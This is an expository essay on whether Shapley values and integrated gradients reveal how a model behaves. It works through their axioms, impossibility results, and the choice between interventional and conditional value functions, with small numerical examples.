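# Whether Shapley values and integrated gradients reveal how a model behaves

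## What Shapley values and integrated gradients compute

Shapley values and integrated gradients are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes one input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and gives every part of it a number meant to represent that part's share in the output. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Integrated gradients add up the model's slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Both methods are widely used. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alarms, cancer diagnosis and chemistry.

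A model here is a function f that takes an input x made of n features, x₁ to xₙ, and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The features might be income, debts and years at the current address in a lending model. They are usually pixels in an image model and words in a text model. A feature attribution is a method that turns f and one particular x into a list of n numbers, one per feature. The list belongs to that x, so a second applicant will generally get a different list from the same model. A reader should be able to learn something about the lender's formula from a large number for income, but not whether people with high incomes repay more often.

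Credit for an output only makes sense relative to some alternative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan observed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Both methods therefore need a baseline, which is a reference input b or a distribution of reference inputs that represents the absence of the cause. For images, the baseline is usually an entirely black picture.

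### Shapley values

In a 1953 paper, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to put a number on what playing a game is worth, and *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988) traces decades of work in cooperative game theory back to that paper. Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a version that is easy to calculate with. A function v assigns to every group S of players the amount the group can be sure of winning, whatever the others do. The players join one at a time, with all orders equally likely, and each player is credited with the change in v when they join. A player's value is their average credit over all the orders.

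One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves. A left and a right glove together sell for a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose one player holds a right glove and two players hold a left glove each. The player with the right glove completes a pair on arrival unless they come first, which happens in a third of the orders, so their value is 2/3. The other two players split the rest and get 1/6 each. The player with the right glove gets more because right gloves are scarce, while either left glove will complete the pair.

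Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only way to divide the winnings that meets four conditions. Interchangeable players get the same amount (symmetry), the amounts add up to what all the players win together (efficiency), and a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (null player). When two games are combined into one, each player gets the sum of what they would get in the two games separately (additivity).

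To carry this over to a model, treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings. The difficulty is v. Three players out of ten can still form a coalition, but a lending model built for ten features will not usually run on three. One early approach was to train a separate model for every subset of the features. Others kept the one model and filled the gaps with values from the training data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these methods and several others under a common description, and proposed a version they called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The attribution to feature i is

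φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of the n! possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, the empty set and the set containing the other feature each get a weight of 1/2. With three, the empty set and the set containing both other features each get 1/3, and each set containing one other feature gets 1/6. The weights add up to 1, so φᵢ is an average of changes in output, as in the glove market.

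The value function v(S) specifies how to handle the features missing from S. In the simplest version, it is the output of f when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take their baseline values, averaged over the baseline if that is a distribution. So v of the empty set is the baseline output, and v of the full set is f(x). Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the features in S, then approximated it by treating the features as independent, which can change the attributions considerably.

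### Integrated gradients

The second method, integrated gradients, starts from the gradient of f at x, which is the list of its slopes there, one per feature. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Used directly as an attribution, the gradient can assign zero to a feature that strongly affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Neural networks often behave like this. Once a picture contains enough evidence for "dog", a little more evidence barely changes the score.

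Their remedy was to collect the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

Here bᵢ is the baseline's value for feature i. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves along the straight line from b to x. The integral is the average slope in feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input. If the baseline is a distribution, the attribution is the average of this result over the distribution. For the function that flattens out, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full change in output.

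This formula also comes from Shapley's work. His 1967 paper also considers a farm whose harvest depends on total labour and total land, in the limit where both are divided among infinitely many small owners. The value of a group of owners is its labour times the average marginal product of labour, plus its land times the average marginal product of land. Both averages are taken along the straight line from zero inputs to the full amounts. Robert Aumann and Shapley developed the idea in a 1974 book, and economists use it to share out the costs of joint projects. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients correspond to this cost-sharing rule.

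The two methods take different paths from the baseline to the input. Shapley values switch features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. Integrated gradients move all the features together along a straight line, in infinitesimal steps. The results can differ substantially. For example, suppose the function is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The first feature to switch changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give x₁ the whole 1 and x₂ nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". Each answer fits a fact about the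 function. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 has no effect, which fits its integrated-gradients score of 0, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0, which fits its Shapley value of 1/2.

Three other methods serve as points of comparison, and all of them stay closer to the input:

- The plain gradient gives each feature the slope of f at x.
- SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients at the resulting points, because the slopes of an image network can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical.
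- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with the copies nearest the input counting most, so that the coefficients become the attributions.

### Completeness and linearity

Shapley values and integrated gradients have two properties in common, and none of the other three methods has both. The first is completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output,

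φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

with the average of f over the baseline in place of f(b) when the baseline is a distribution. For Shapley values this is simple bookkeeping. In any one order the features take the output from its baseline level to f(x) step by step, so the steps add up to the total difference, and an average over orders does not disturb the sum. For integrated gradients it is the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line.

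The calculus requires slopes to exist. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this condition is too weak, because the line from b to x may run along a crease, where f is not differentiable. For example, the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), has a crease wherever x₁ = x₂, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on it. Completeness holds if f is smooth, or if its steepness is bounded and it has slopes at almost every point of the line.

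Linearity is the second property. In the sense that matters here, it concerns models without interactions, where the output is a sum of separate terms, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). A linear method gives feature i the attribution it would get if fᵢ were the whole model. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a related condition: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their attributions. Add the condition that a feature on which the model does not depend gets zero, and the version for models without interactions follows.)

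Together, the two properties determine every attribution in such a model, so Shapley values, integrated gradients and any other complete and linear method must give feature i the value fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ). For a linear model with the average input as the baseline, this is the feature's weight wᵢ times its difference from its average, as Lundberg and Lee note. If a lender's score contains the term 3 × income, and an applicant earns two units more than average, income gets 6. If the applicant's income were average and everything else stayed the same, the score would be exactly 6 lower.

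Completeness is appealing because it turns a list of scores into an account of where the output came from. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a certain target. Because the attributions add up to the prediction, the researchers could calculate that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. The entries of a gradient do not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot be used to calculate such shares.

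Researchers also had few other ways to choose a method, because nobody knows what the right attribution to a pixel would be. One popular test was to scramble the pixels with the highest attributions and see how far the score falls. But a scrambled picture looks like nothing the network saw in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of could separate odd effects of altering the data, a badly behaved model and a badly behaved attribution method. So they turned to axioms, conditions that a method should satisfy whatever the model. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds permanently. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the completeness of integrated gradients is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about some dataset.

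Axioms can also single out one method. Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that assign each feature a number and add up the numbers. Besides completeness at the explained input and a technical condition on missing features, they required consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Once the value function is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy all these conditions. Other authors found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. One of those sets includes both completeness and linearity.

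These theorems correctly show that anyone who wants a certain list of properties must use a certain formula. None of the axioms concerns whether the method lets a user work out what the model would do with a different input. The user can do this when the model has no interactions, but most people use these methods because their model does have them.

### One set of attributions, many functions

A simple example of the effect of interactions compares two models with two features each, the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. Both models return 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

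With two features, the Shapley value of x₁ is half of what x₁ adds on its own plus half of what it adds once x₂ is present. In the product, x₁ adds 0 on its own, because 1 × 0 = 0, and 1 once x₂ is present, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the average, x₁ adds 1/2 in either case, so its Shapley value is also 1/2. Integrated gradients multiplies the distance x₁ moves from the baseline to the input, which is 1, by the mean slope in x₁ along the straight line between them. That line consists of the points (α, α), with α between 0 and 1. The slope of the product in x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the line and has a mean of 1/2. The slope of the average is 1/2 everywhere, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1/2 in both models. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither model, so x₂ also gets 1/2 under both methods.

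All four calculations give the same pair of numbers, 1/2 and 1/2. But if x₁ changes to 0 and x₂ stays at 1, the product drops from 1 to 0, while the average only drops to 1/2. Both methods also give 1/2 and 1/2 for a third function, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which stays at 1 after the same change.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Attributions, both methods | Output at (0, 1) | Slope in x₁ at (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
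| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

On inputs of 0 and 1, the first model is a logical "and", which outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and the third is an "or", which outputs 1 if either is. A lender asking what happens when an applicant loses one of two qualifications would care which of these the model resembles, but their attributions are identical. The plain gradient, despite its faults, does differ among the three models here.

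The three models in the table are the cases c = 0, c = 1/2 and c = 1 of the function c(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − 2c)x₁x₂. For any number c, this function is 0 at the baseline, 1 at the input and symmetric in its two features, so both methods must attribute 1/2 to each. Its output at (0, 1) is c. With c = 2, setting x₁ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, even though x₁ has a positive attribution.

The attributions give some information about the function. For instance, they rule out 3x₁ − 2x₂, which also goes from 0 to 1 but gets attributions of 3 and −2. A user who already knew that the model had no interactions could also read off the exact effect of removing x₁, as with the lender's income term. Without such prior knowledge, the same attribution of 1/2 isn't enough to determine that effect.

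People do draw conclusions about functions from such numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. One question asked whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, and they concluded from the attributions that the model used the word "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how the model would classify other questions, with other names in them, and a high attribution on one question is not enough to establish it. In their chemistry work, by contrast, the evidence came from the architecture. They suspected a problem in a second network because atoms with quite different neighbours were getting identical attributions, and when they inspected the architecture, they found that it was not combining the information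 about atoms and pairs of atoms properly.

The question is what someone can conclude about a function from its attributions, and what else they must know about it first. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible classes of models, a user who relies on the attributions alone may do no better than guessing. How widely this result applies depends on what the user wants to know about the model.

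## Stating the question about the model so that an answer can be wrong

People usually look at attributions to find out which features matter to a model, but "matter" can mean several things. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A regulator may want to know whether race or sex unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. A physician may want to confirm that a clinical model does not rely on biologically irrelevant features. A developer may want to find and remove features that a model never uses. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can answer all three questions.

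*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) makes this a general requirement. It treats an attribution as a statistic of a function. The attribution turns f, a data distribution and one input into a few numbers, much as the mean turns a distribution into one number. In the paper's terms, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they give the nearest input with a different prediction, which shows what would have to change. Feature attributions don't meet it, because methods that are all supposed to measure importance give very different numbers for the same prediction, so they can't all be formalising the same concept.

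Shapley values and integrated gradients both have uniqueness theorems, yet they disagree about a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂), so having such a theorem doesn't settle what importance means. Bordt and colleagues do accept that if a concept must have certain properties, and only one formula has them, then the formula captures the concept. But to choose between the two methods' sets of axioms, a user has to know how the numbers will be used.

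### Four questions as hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues make the purpose explicit by turning each question into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is a claim about the model that the user keeps unless the evidence counts against it, and the alternative is the claim the user then adopts. For questions about one input x, the user also chooses a range δ, so that feature j may vary between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ while the other features stay fixed. A tolerance ε sets how large a change in output must be to count.

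| Question | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the output react to small changes in the feature? | No move of up to δ changes the output by more than ε | Some move of up to δ does |
| Which way should the feature move to raise the output? | Upward moves of up to δ give a higher output, on average, than downward moves | Downward moves give a higher output |
| Does the model use a feature it should ignore? | The output is constant over the range | The output varies by at least ε over the range |
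| Can the feature go altogether? | The output does not depend on the feature at any input that can occur | At some such input it does |

The second question is that of recourse, which a rejected loan applicant would ask. The third concerns spurious features, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, and there the range has to be wide enough to include adding or removing the watermark. (The formula for this null hypothesis in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper has an output of zero, but their text describes an output that does not change.)

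The fourth question comes up when attributions are used to decide whether a clinical trial can drop one of its criteria for admitting patients, a use that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss. It covers more than a single input. If a watermark changes a model's output only when the X-ray also shows a fracture, the third null hypothesis can be true for thousands of patients while the fourth is false. A model can also depend on a column of the data that a retrained model would not need. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, a developer could delete that column and train a new model without losing anything.

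### Specificity, sensitivity and guessing

A test is a rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For instance, a user might reject "the output is constant" whenever the feature's attribution is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects it when it is false. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error and keeping a false one is a type II error, so their probabilities are one minus the specificity and one minus the sensitivity. (Bilodeau and colleagues' paper has these two names the wrong way round.)

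Suppose someone tries the rule on 200 models whose behaviour they already know. The output is constant in 100 of them, and the rule keeps the null hypothesis for 80 of these, a specificity of 80%. The output varies in the other 100, and the rule rejects the null hypothesis for 70 of these, a sensitivity of 70%. Rejecting at random 70% of the time, regardless of the model, would give the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 30%. The two rates add up to 1 whenever the decision is made at random like this, which Bilodeau and colleagues call random guessing. The rule's rates add up to 1.5, so the attributions give it some information about whether the output varies.

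A rule can have high accuracy even if it is only guessing. If the output varied in 180 of the 200 models, a rule that always rejected would be right 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

These rates describe 200 particular models, and the user's model may be unlike them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore take the lowest rate over all models in the class that satisfy the hypothesis in question. For example, the logical "and" and "or" have identical attributions. Suppose a user knows that the model is one of the two and wants to test whether the output at (1, 1) stays the same when x₁ drops to 0. It does for "or" but not for "and", yet any rule that uses only the attributions must reject with the same probability p in both cases. Its specificity is 1 − p and its sensitivity is p, the same as rejecting at random with probability p. Adding more models to the class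 can only lower these worst-case rates. The impossibility theorem extends the result to every complete and linear method, for sufficiently rich classes of models.

### Common readings that are false

The same mismatch arises without interactions. Suppose a lender's score includes the term c(6 − c), where c is the number of credit cards, and no other term involves c. The term is 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0 for zero to six cards. If the baseline is an applicant with no cards, completeness and linearity force the attribution to equal the term itself. Bilodeau and colleagues reject several common readings of attributions, and small examples are enough to refute them:

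- *A feature with zero attribution is unused, or the output does not react to it.* An applicant with six cards gets an attribution of 0, but giving up one card would raise the score by 5.
- *A feature that the output does not react to gets an attribution near zero.* The function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat gives an attribution of 1 at x = 2, where small moves change nothing.
- *A positive attribution means that more of the feature would raise the output.* An applicant with four cards gets an attribution of 8, but a fifth card would lower the score by 3.

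The 8 in the last case is a correct answer to a different question, which is how far the score would fall if the applicant had no cards. Bordt and colleagues list other misreadings from the literature, such as the claim that a classifier is fair if a protected attribute like race gets zero attribution. They recommend using an existing fairness measure to assess fairness.

### Why the range matters

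An applicant with two cards might ask whether to get more. One more card raises the score from 8 to 9, but four more lower it to 0, so the advice depends on how many cards the applicant is considering. Whether a null hypothesis is true also depends on the range of changes considered. For an applicant with three cards and a tolerance of 2, the output does not react to a change of one card, which lowers the score by 1 point, but it does react to a change of three, which lowers the score by 9.

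Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, gave a general account of how methods differ in this respect. In their framework, an explanation is a simple function g that approximates f around the input. To specify a method, one chooses a class of simple functions, a distribution of altered inputs (the neighbourhood) and a measure of error, and the explanation is the g with the smallest expected error. They proved that eight methods have this form, all with linear g:

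| Method | Neighbourhood |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | Normally distributed noise around the input, in the limit of very little noise |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed noise of a fixed size around the input |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the straight line from zero to the input |
| Kernel SHAP, a regression that yields Shapley values | Copies of the input with some features set to zero |

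The word "neighbourhood" is generous for the last two, which reach all the way to the baseline.

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the simple class can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation g is on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least d. The proof uses the input where g is most wrong. The error there is at least d, because no function in the class has a worst-case error smaller than d. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input.

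For example, if c is treated as continuous, every straight line differs from the credit-card term by at least 4.5 somewhere between zero and six cards, so d is 4.5. The term's slope at two cards is 2, which gives the approximation 4 + 2c. This is off by 1 at one or three cards, but by 16 at six.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. As Han and colleagues point out, it rules nothing out when f itself belongs to the simple class, because d is then zero. The second neighbourhood may include inputs far from x that no user cares about or that never occur, and g may be accurate on most of it, since the theorem concerns only the largest error. The proof also shows only that no explanation is accurate everywhere, not that some other explanation would do better on the second neighbourhood. Another explanation does do better in the credit card example, where 30 − 5c is nearly exact between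 five and six cards, while 4 + 2c is off by at least 9. But a poor approximation can still give the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The line 4 + 2c overestimates the score at three cards but correctly implies that a third card helps.

One of Han and colleagues' experiments supports the practical point better. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, altering its lowest-ranked ones should barely change the prediction. When the researchers set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. So which kind of method does best on a benchmark like this depends on how the benchmark alters the features.

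Attribution methods can give different answers even for a linear model. For the lender's term 3 × income, the gradient is 3, while Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 6 for the applicant in the earlier example. Han and colleagues count this against Shapley values and integrated gradients, because the model's actual weight is 3. But 6 is the right number for someone who wants to know how much of the score came from income.

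### Disagreements about the framework

Some researchers want explanations to serve broad aims such as trust and general understanding, not just answer narrow questions. Bordt and colleagues describe this as the main alternative to their own view, and say it rests on the idea that a model's explanations should work like those people give for their own behaviour. They consider the resemblance superficial. There is a better case for leaving the question open when the user is only looking for ideas. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, allow that the lack of guarantees may not be a big problem for exploring data or debugging code. A developer who notices a high attribution on a watermark can test whether the model relies on it, and loses only some time if it doesn't.

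*InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on explaining Shapley values with additive models, objects that the tests concern a whole neighbourhood while a SHAP value describes a single point, and that SHAP values traced over many points would easily answer them. Because of completeness, a full trace does determine the model's outputs over the range once the baseline output is known, but anyone who can compute that trace can run the model at the same points and skip the attributions. The paper also argues that the real weakness of SHAP is its handling of interactions, and that tests which move a single feature cannot expose it. The credit-card example does fail without any interaction. However, the "and" and "or" models differ only because of their interaction, and moving x₁ alone is enough to tell them apart.

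Attributions may not contain the answer to a question, even when it is stated clearly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two problems: measuring something other than what the claim is about, and having several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. A precise hypothesis helps with the first problem. The "and" and "or" models are an example of the second, even though the question about them is clear. The paper also argues that the questions should be explicitly causal, about what the system would do under an intervention, and that this is missing from Bordt and colleagues' analogy with statistics.

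Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that questions about f alone are not enough. In one of their examples, the feature X₂ is a nuisance independent of the target Y, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y. If a tester moves X₂ and keeps X₁ fixed, the output moves by the same amount, so the model appears to use a feature unrelated to its target. But in the real data X₁ falls when X₂ rises, and the output does not depend on X₂. A medical model might use age this way, to correct a blood-pressure reading when the disease itself is unrelated to age. A regulator who saw only that the output reacts to age could mistake the correction for discrimination. The hypothesis therefore has to specify what the other features do when one moves, as well as how far it moves.

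## Choosing what stands in for a missing feature

Whether a model's output responds to one feature can depend on the values of the others. Every term in the Shapley formula involves a subset S of known features, but the model still needs values for the rest, so the analyst must choose where those values come from. Integrated gradients require a baseline and a path from it to the input. These choices can determine whether a feature gets all of the credit or none.

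### Two ways to fill the gaps

Suppose a lending model uses income and education, and S contains only education. To compute v(S), one keeps the applicant's own education and fills in incomes from the data. The interventional value function uses the incomes of all applicants. The conditional value function uses only the incomes of applicants with the same education. In symbols, with R for the features outside S and E for an average over the data:

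interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

(Many papers call them "marginal" and "observational".) If income and education are independent, the two averages are the same, because education then carries no information about income.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much they can differ otherwise. Two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂, and the input is (1, 1).

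| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. The interventional calculation draws x₁ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output stays at 1/2. In the conditional calculation, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1.

Averaging over the two orders gives interventional values of ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 1/4 for x₁ and, by the same sum, 1/4 for x₂, so half of the credit goes to a feature that the model does not use.

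This is consistent with Shapley's null-player condition, which applies to the game v rather than to f. In the conditional game, x₂ is not a null player, because it raises v from 1/2 to 1 on its own. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict this way, as does *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). The axioms hold for any v, but a user can learn something about f from them only if a feature that f ignores adds nothing to v.

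Conditional values also lose linearity. The model f = x₁ has no interactions, so a linear method would give x₂ a value of 0, but conditional values can give x₂ credit if it is correlated with x₁. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that in a linear model, conditional values are guaranteed to equal weight times distance from the average only if the features are independent. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns complete and linear methods, so it does not directly cover conditional values of dependent features.

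That is no reason to expect more from them. Conditional values depend only on the outputs at inputs that occur, which in this example are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any model that returns 0 at the one and 1 at the other gets the same pair of numbers:

| Model | Interventional values at (1, 1) | Conditional values at (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
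| x₁x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Someone who wants to know which of the two features the model reads learns nothing from the conditional values.

### The case for breaking the correlations

Lundberg and Lee defined conditional values, but their approximation treats the features as independent and so yields interventional ones. Other researchers later tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake and that the interventional values were already the right quantity.

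Their argument is causal. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. Those numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them by hand and lets the others vary as they usually do. Setting x₂ to 1 by hand gives no information about x₁, whereas observing x₂ = 1 does. The average output under such an intervention is the interventional v(S), which can be computed without knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

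This is hard to fault as an argument about the program, but the accompanying experiments add less. Janzing and colleagues computed both interventional and conditional values for linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and measured how far each attribution was from the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The interventional values came closer, but in a linear model they are equal to that product. The experiments therefore measure how much the conditional values differ from the interventional ones and don't settle which a user should want.

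Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional values on practical grounds. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional values gave credit to the other seven as well. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features get equal credit. With the noise, no two patients share exactly the same value for any feature, so once one feature is known, the only matching record is the patient's own, and v jumps straight to f(x). Whichever feature comes first in an order gets the whole difference, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. One can count near matches instead of exact ones, but the attributions then depend on how "near" is defined. This second problem comes from estimating the conditional distribution from raw data, and a better estimate would fix it, but the seven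 unused features would still get credit.

The choice matters when auditing a model for fairness. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company that scores applicants by two features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. Nine in ten applicants are male, and all the good lifters are men. One model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who lifts well, the conditional values are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, so an auditor would think the model relies on both equally. The interventional values are 0.10 and 0. Conversely, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a developer who has deliberately kept a sensitive feature out of a model may still find that it has a large conditional attribution.

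### Inputs that never occur

The interventional choice has a price, and the example with two equal features shows where it comes from. To compute v for x₂ alone, one has to run the model on (0, 1), which never occurs. Let a be the output at (0, 1) and b the output at (1, 0), and keep the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) at 0 and 1. The interventional values at (1, 1) are then

φ₁ = (1 + b − a)/4 and φ₂ = (1 + a − b)/4

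The model f = x₁ has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives attributions of 1/2 and 0, as before. A model with a = 5 and b = 0 gives −1 and 3/2. It is just as accurate on every input that occurs, and the training data don't determine its outputs on the other two inputs.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a more realistic case in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Data scientists often add a feature computed from others, such as x₃ = x₁x₂. Filling in x₃ without regard to x₁ and x₂ almost always produces an input where x₃ does not equal x₁x₂, and the explanation then depends on how the model extrapolates to that input. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack by other researchers, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair. In *How to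 safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that a model's outputs on such artificial inputs can even hide a feature's influence entirely.

How serious this is depends on what the user wants to know. The output at (0, 1) is a fact about the function. It may well matter to an engineer who worries about faulty sensors or mistyped forms, but a doctor who only enters data from real patients has no use for it.

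Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22, because the conditional one has problems too. With n features, it requires modeling up to 2ⁿ different conditional distributions, which can take more work than building the model under study. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) compares a range of estimators.

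Conditional values also depend on which features are included. Let A and B be independent features, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and let the model be their product. At (1, 1), A and B each get 3/8. Adding a feature C that is an exact copy of B doesn't change the model's predictions, but it changes the values. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list C as a feature will therefore report different values for the same model. Interventional values avoid this problem as long as the model ignores C, because C then gets 0 and the values of A and B don't change.

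One attempt to escape the dilemma, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), weights the model's output by the input's probability, so that combinations that never occur have no effect. The attributions then add up to a difference in the product of output and probability, so an unusual patient can get small attributions just for being unusual. In the example with two equal features and a baseline of (0, 0), this method again gives both features the same credit.

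*Causal Shapley Values*, a 2020 paper, introduced a method of the same name that actively sets the known features to their values and lets the other features respond as they would in reality. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal to 1 too, and both features get 1/4. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't affect x₁, and the values are 1/2 and 0. This method is the natural choice for someone who plans to change a feature in the world and not just on the form, but it requires them to know which features cause which, and they often can't determine that from the data alone.

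### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither value function is right in general. Interventional values suit people who want to know about the model, and conditional values suit people who use the model to learn about the world.

To illustrate the first use, they trained a linear model on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict the log odds of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked by interventional values. No other ranking could have done better, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the output by exactly that feature's interventional value. The experiment is best read as showing what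 interventional values mean in a linear model.

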